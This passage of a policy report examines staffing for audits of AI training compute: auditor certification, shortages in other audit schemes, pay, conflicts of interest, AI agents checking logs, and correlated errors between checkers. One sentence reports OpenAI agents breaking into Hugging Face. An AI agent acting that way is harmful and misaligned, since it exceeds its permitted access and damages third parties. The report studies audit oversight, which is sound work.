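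The organisations that sell certificates have mixed interests. A professional association earns money from exams and membership, and some of the others also sell courses or audits. Faveri and Auld saw the early providers as competing to make their certificate the one employers ask for. That competition rewards a well-known name and an exam that many people can pass at least as much as it rewards a hard exam.

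The certificates can show that someone understands risk management and the AI Act. But their syllabuses cover governance, bias and management systems, and a candidate could pass without knowing that a chip's datasheet may list double the relevant peak speed. An accreditation body should therefore give them little weight when assessing whether someone can audit training compute.

British assurance firms have trouble finding people with the right mix of skills. The government's roadmap puts a skills framework before any certification, but most certificates on sale came before such a framework.

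### Shortages in other schemes

Faveri and Auld warn governments not to assume that competent auditors exist. One of their cases is the EU's biofuel rules. From 2009, fuel companies had to arrange independent audits showing that their biofuel cut greenhouse gas emissions by enough and did not come from land such as primary forest. The European Commission left most of the organising to private certification schemes, which needed its approval.

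Capacity appeared quickly. The Commission approved seven schemes in 2011, and there were 19 by 2014. Rules on auditors' competence took longer. Under the 2010 criteria, audit firms needed suitable general skills and individual auditors needed relevant knowledge. Until 2015, schemes did not have to publish which audit firms they used or who accredited them. By 2022, the Commission also expected schemes to run training courses and track whether each auditor's training was up to date. In the meantime, schemes set up by industry could aim for just the EU minimum and compete with older schemes that had spent money consulting environmental groups and others.

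A government that creates demand for audits can expect firms to offer them, and it should worry more about the quality of those audits. But strict entry requirements can leave too little capacity, as happened with medical devices in the EU. A 2017 regulation made notified bodies, the private firms that certify medical devices, requalify under stricter requirements. They could not recertify every device in time. Because patients needed the devices, the EU in 2023 postponed the May 2024 deadline for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk. A compute scheme with strict entry rules and a fixed starting date could also run short of auditors and have to consider postponement, which developers would have strong reason to argue for.

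The biofuel rules also contain two good ideas for saving auditors' time. A producer could use a default figure for its emissions savings instead of calculating its own, and the EU set the defaults low enough that few producers would gain from them unfairly. Small farmers whose farms were similar enough could also share an audit, in which the auditor visited only a sample of the farms.

A compute scheme could have defaults too. A small developer might accept a default utilisation of 60%, the top of the usual range, instead of measuring its own. If it had rented 1,600 H100s for 100 days and trained in 16-bit format, the default total would be about 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The auditor would only need to confirm the rental bill and the number format, which might take two or three days. A developer whose default total exceeded 10^25 FLOP could pay to have its utilisation measured. Shared audits seem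 less useful, because developers' clusters are rarely as alike as neighbouring farms.

Some safeguards make a shortage of auditors worse. Faveri and Auld note that limits on repeat audits work only if there are enough auditors to take over. They also warn that entry requirements can protect firms already in the market, as American financial rules did for the established credit rating agencies in the 1970s. If there were six audit firms and a developer had to change firms every three years, conflicts of interest at two of the other five would leave it with three possible successors.

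### How much AI agents could check

Much of a compute audit is reading very long logs, which AI agents do well. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe auditors in other fields using agents to test every record instead of a sample. Chiodo complains that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving none, because nobody can read them all. An agent can read them all, but it can't replace the conversations with staff that he thinks auditors mainly need.

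Dean and Larsen would use a mixture of AI and people to sort a developer's computing jobs by purpose. For a compute audit, an AI agent could label every job in the scheduler and a person could check a sample. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 4% of the yearly chip-hours of a developer with 20,000 H100s. If the person drew jobs at random, with each job's chance proportional to its chip-hours, 74 draws would have a 95% chance of including part of such a run. Checking them at half an hour each would take about a week, though the person would still have to recognise that a job was part of the run. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 sampled projects for another purpose, but a sample of 30 would miss the run 29% of the time.

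If agents reduced each audit from 60 person-days to 25, the 40 audits would need five full-time people instead of twelve. But six firms with two lead auditors each would still need as many qualified people as before.

The more serious difficulty is that an agent may make the same mistakes as the company it is checking. Developers' staff increasingly use their own models to write software and compile reports. An auditor whose agent runs on the same family of models may overlook whatever the developer's agent overlooked. Ghanem and Al-Bander put this in a formula from reliability engineering. If each of two checkers misses a fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

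chance that both miss it = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose two checkers each miss one error in five. If their misses are independent, they will both miss 4% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will both miss 12%. At a correlation of 1, they will both miss the same 20%, so the second checker adds nothing. Adding more agents of the same kind barely helps. At a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two.

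The correlation for log checking is unknown, and Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the values behind their headline results. But they cite one measurement from a related task, in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Choosing a different company's model therefore helps less than one might hope. They also cite an older experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain, so people make correlated errors too.

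The outside inquiry into the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face shows how hard it is for investigators to avoid depending on the company they investigate. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, the investigator, used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied that access free. METR's main tool was a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, though METR may well have had no better option.

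If a compute auditor uses a model hosted by Anthropic to audit OpenAI, it sends one developer's training logs to another. The auditor can avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on a machine inside the audited developer's building. Such models are some months behind the best ones, which shouldn't matter much for reading logs. For arithmetic, an ordinary program is better than any model because a second person can read the code and get the same answer every time they run it.

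Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which supervises financial audits, reported in 2025 that the largest audit firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality. An accreditation body for compute auditors could require such monitoring from the start. The trial audits with planted errors would work for AI agents as well as for people, and the body could repeat them whenever a firm changed its model. A person should sign the opinion and redo the few calculations it depends on, by hand or with a separate program.

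### Numbers, pay or conflicts of interest

Opinions differ on why qualified people are hard to find. Chiodo's remark about matching every role suggests that there are too few. For compute, a shortage would probably be a problem only at the start. Suppose a trainee must take part in three audits before leading one, and each of 40 audits a year has room for two trainees. The scheme could then train about 26 people a year, twice as many as the central estimate requires. Developers would have to accept the extra visitors, and somebody would have to lead the first audits.

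Low pay is a more common explanation, and it is a good one for public bodies. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists, and an accreditation body that needs one person who understands chips has to hire them on a public salary. The explanation is less convincing for audit firms. A fee of $500,000 for 60 days' work comes to more than $8,000 a day, or about $1.7 million a year for each full-time auditor. Even if half of that went on insurance, offices and AI tools, the firm could make a competitive offer to most engineers.

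Conflicts of interest are the hardest of the three to solve with money. Suppose 300 people in the world have run training jobs large enough to matter, and 80% of them still work for a developer or for a cloud company that has invested in one. That leaves 60. If half of those hold shares in a former employer, 30 remain, and a cooling-off period would rule out some of them for a year or more. Twelve auditors could still come from that group, but only if nearly half of it wanted the job. Higher pay might even worsen the conflicts if it attracts people who plan to return to a developer afterwards.

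Auditors can also lose their independence on the job. Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, both worry about Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators desks inside the company. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge, go to staff drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A compute auditor who visits for three weeks faces less of this risk than an evaluator who stays for a year, which favours short visits by a team based elsewhere.

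Other schemes will compete for the same few people. The White House accord required six American companies to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. California's legislature has passed SB 813, which would have a state agency certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028. The AI Office is working on a system to score external evaluators on their qualifications and their managerial, financial and operational independence from the developer. Together, these plans will push up fees before they produce many new auditors. Engineers may also prefer other work to compute audits, which are narrow and rather dull.

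### Shared experts and public employees

Firms could share their scarcest specialists. If each audit needs 20 days from a chip or training specialist, 40 audits take 800 days, or four full-time people. Eight specialists working half-time could serve all six firms, and there would be enough of them for the audit team and the independent reviewer to use different experts. The AVR's rule on contracting individuals would already allow this.

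The pool would need a suitable employer. The rules on independence exclude the national accreditation body and make the AI Office an awkward choice. A public supercomputing centre or a university could employ the engineers and lend them out for a few weeks at a time, so that they didn't grow too close to the people they worked with. However, if the eight shared specialists all learned the same wrong way to count recomputed operations, all six firms would make the same error.

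The EU has shown that it can recruit independent experts part-time. In June 2026, it appointed 60 to a scientific panel under the AI Act, as Stan reports. If each member gave 40 days a year to compute audits, they would supply the 2,400 days in the central estimate. They have other jobs and duties, and the EU did not choose them for their knowledge of scheduler logs, but their appointment is a fair sign that part-time public work attracts people whom a full-time public salary might not.

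A government could also employ the auditors directly. A single public team of twelve would avoid the duplication of six small firms that each keep two lead auditors half busy. It could move people between audits when several training runs ended together, and one employer could check every auditor's shareholdings and past jobs for conflicts of interest. But if the team repeatedly missed the same kind of problem, no rival firm could notice.

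Using public employees only for the repeat audits would keep some of both advantages. Private firms would do the first audits, and the public team would repeat them from the original logs, using its own software and preferably a different AI model. Repeating 20 of the 40 audits at 60 days each takes six full-time people. A government could afford to pay six people well, and they would see more developers' clusters in a year than any private auditor, so the job might appeal to engineers who would find two audits a year boring.
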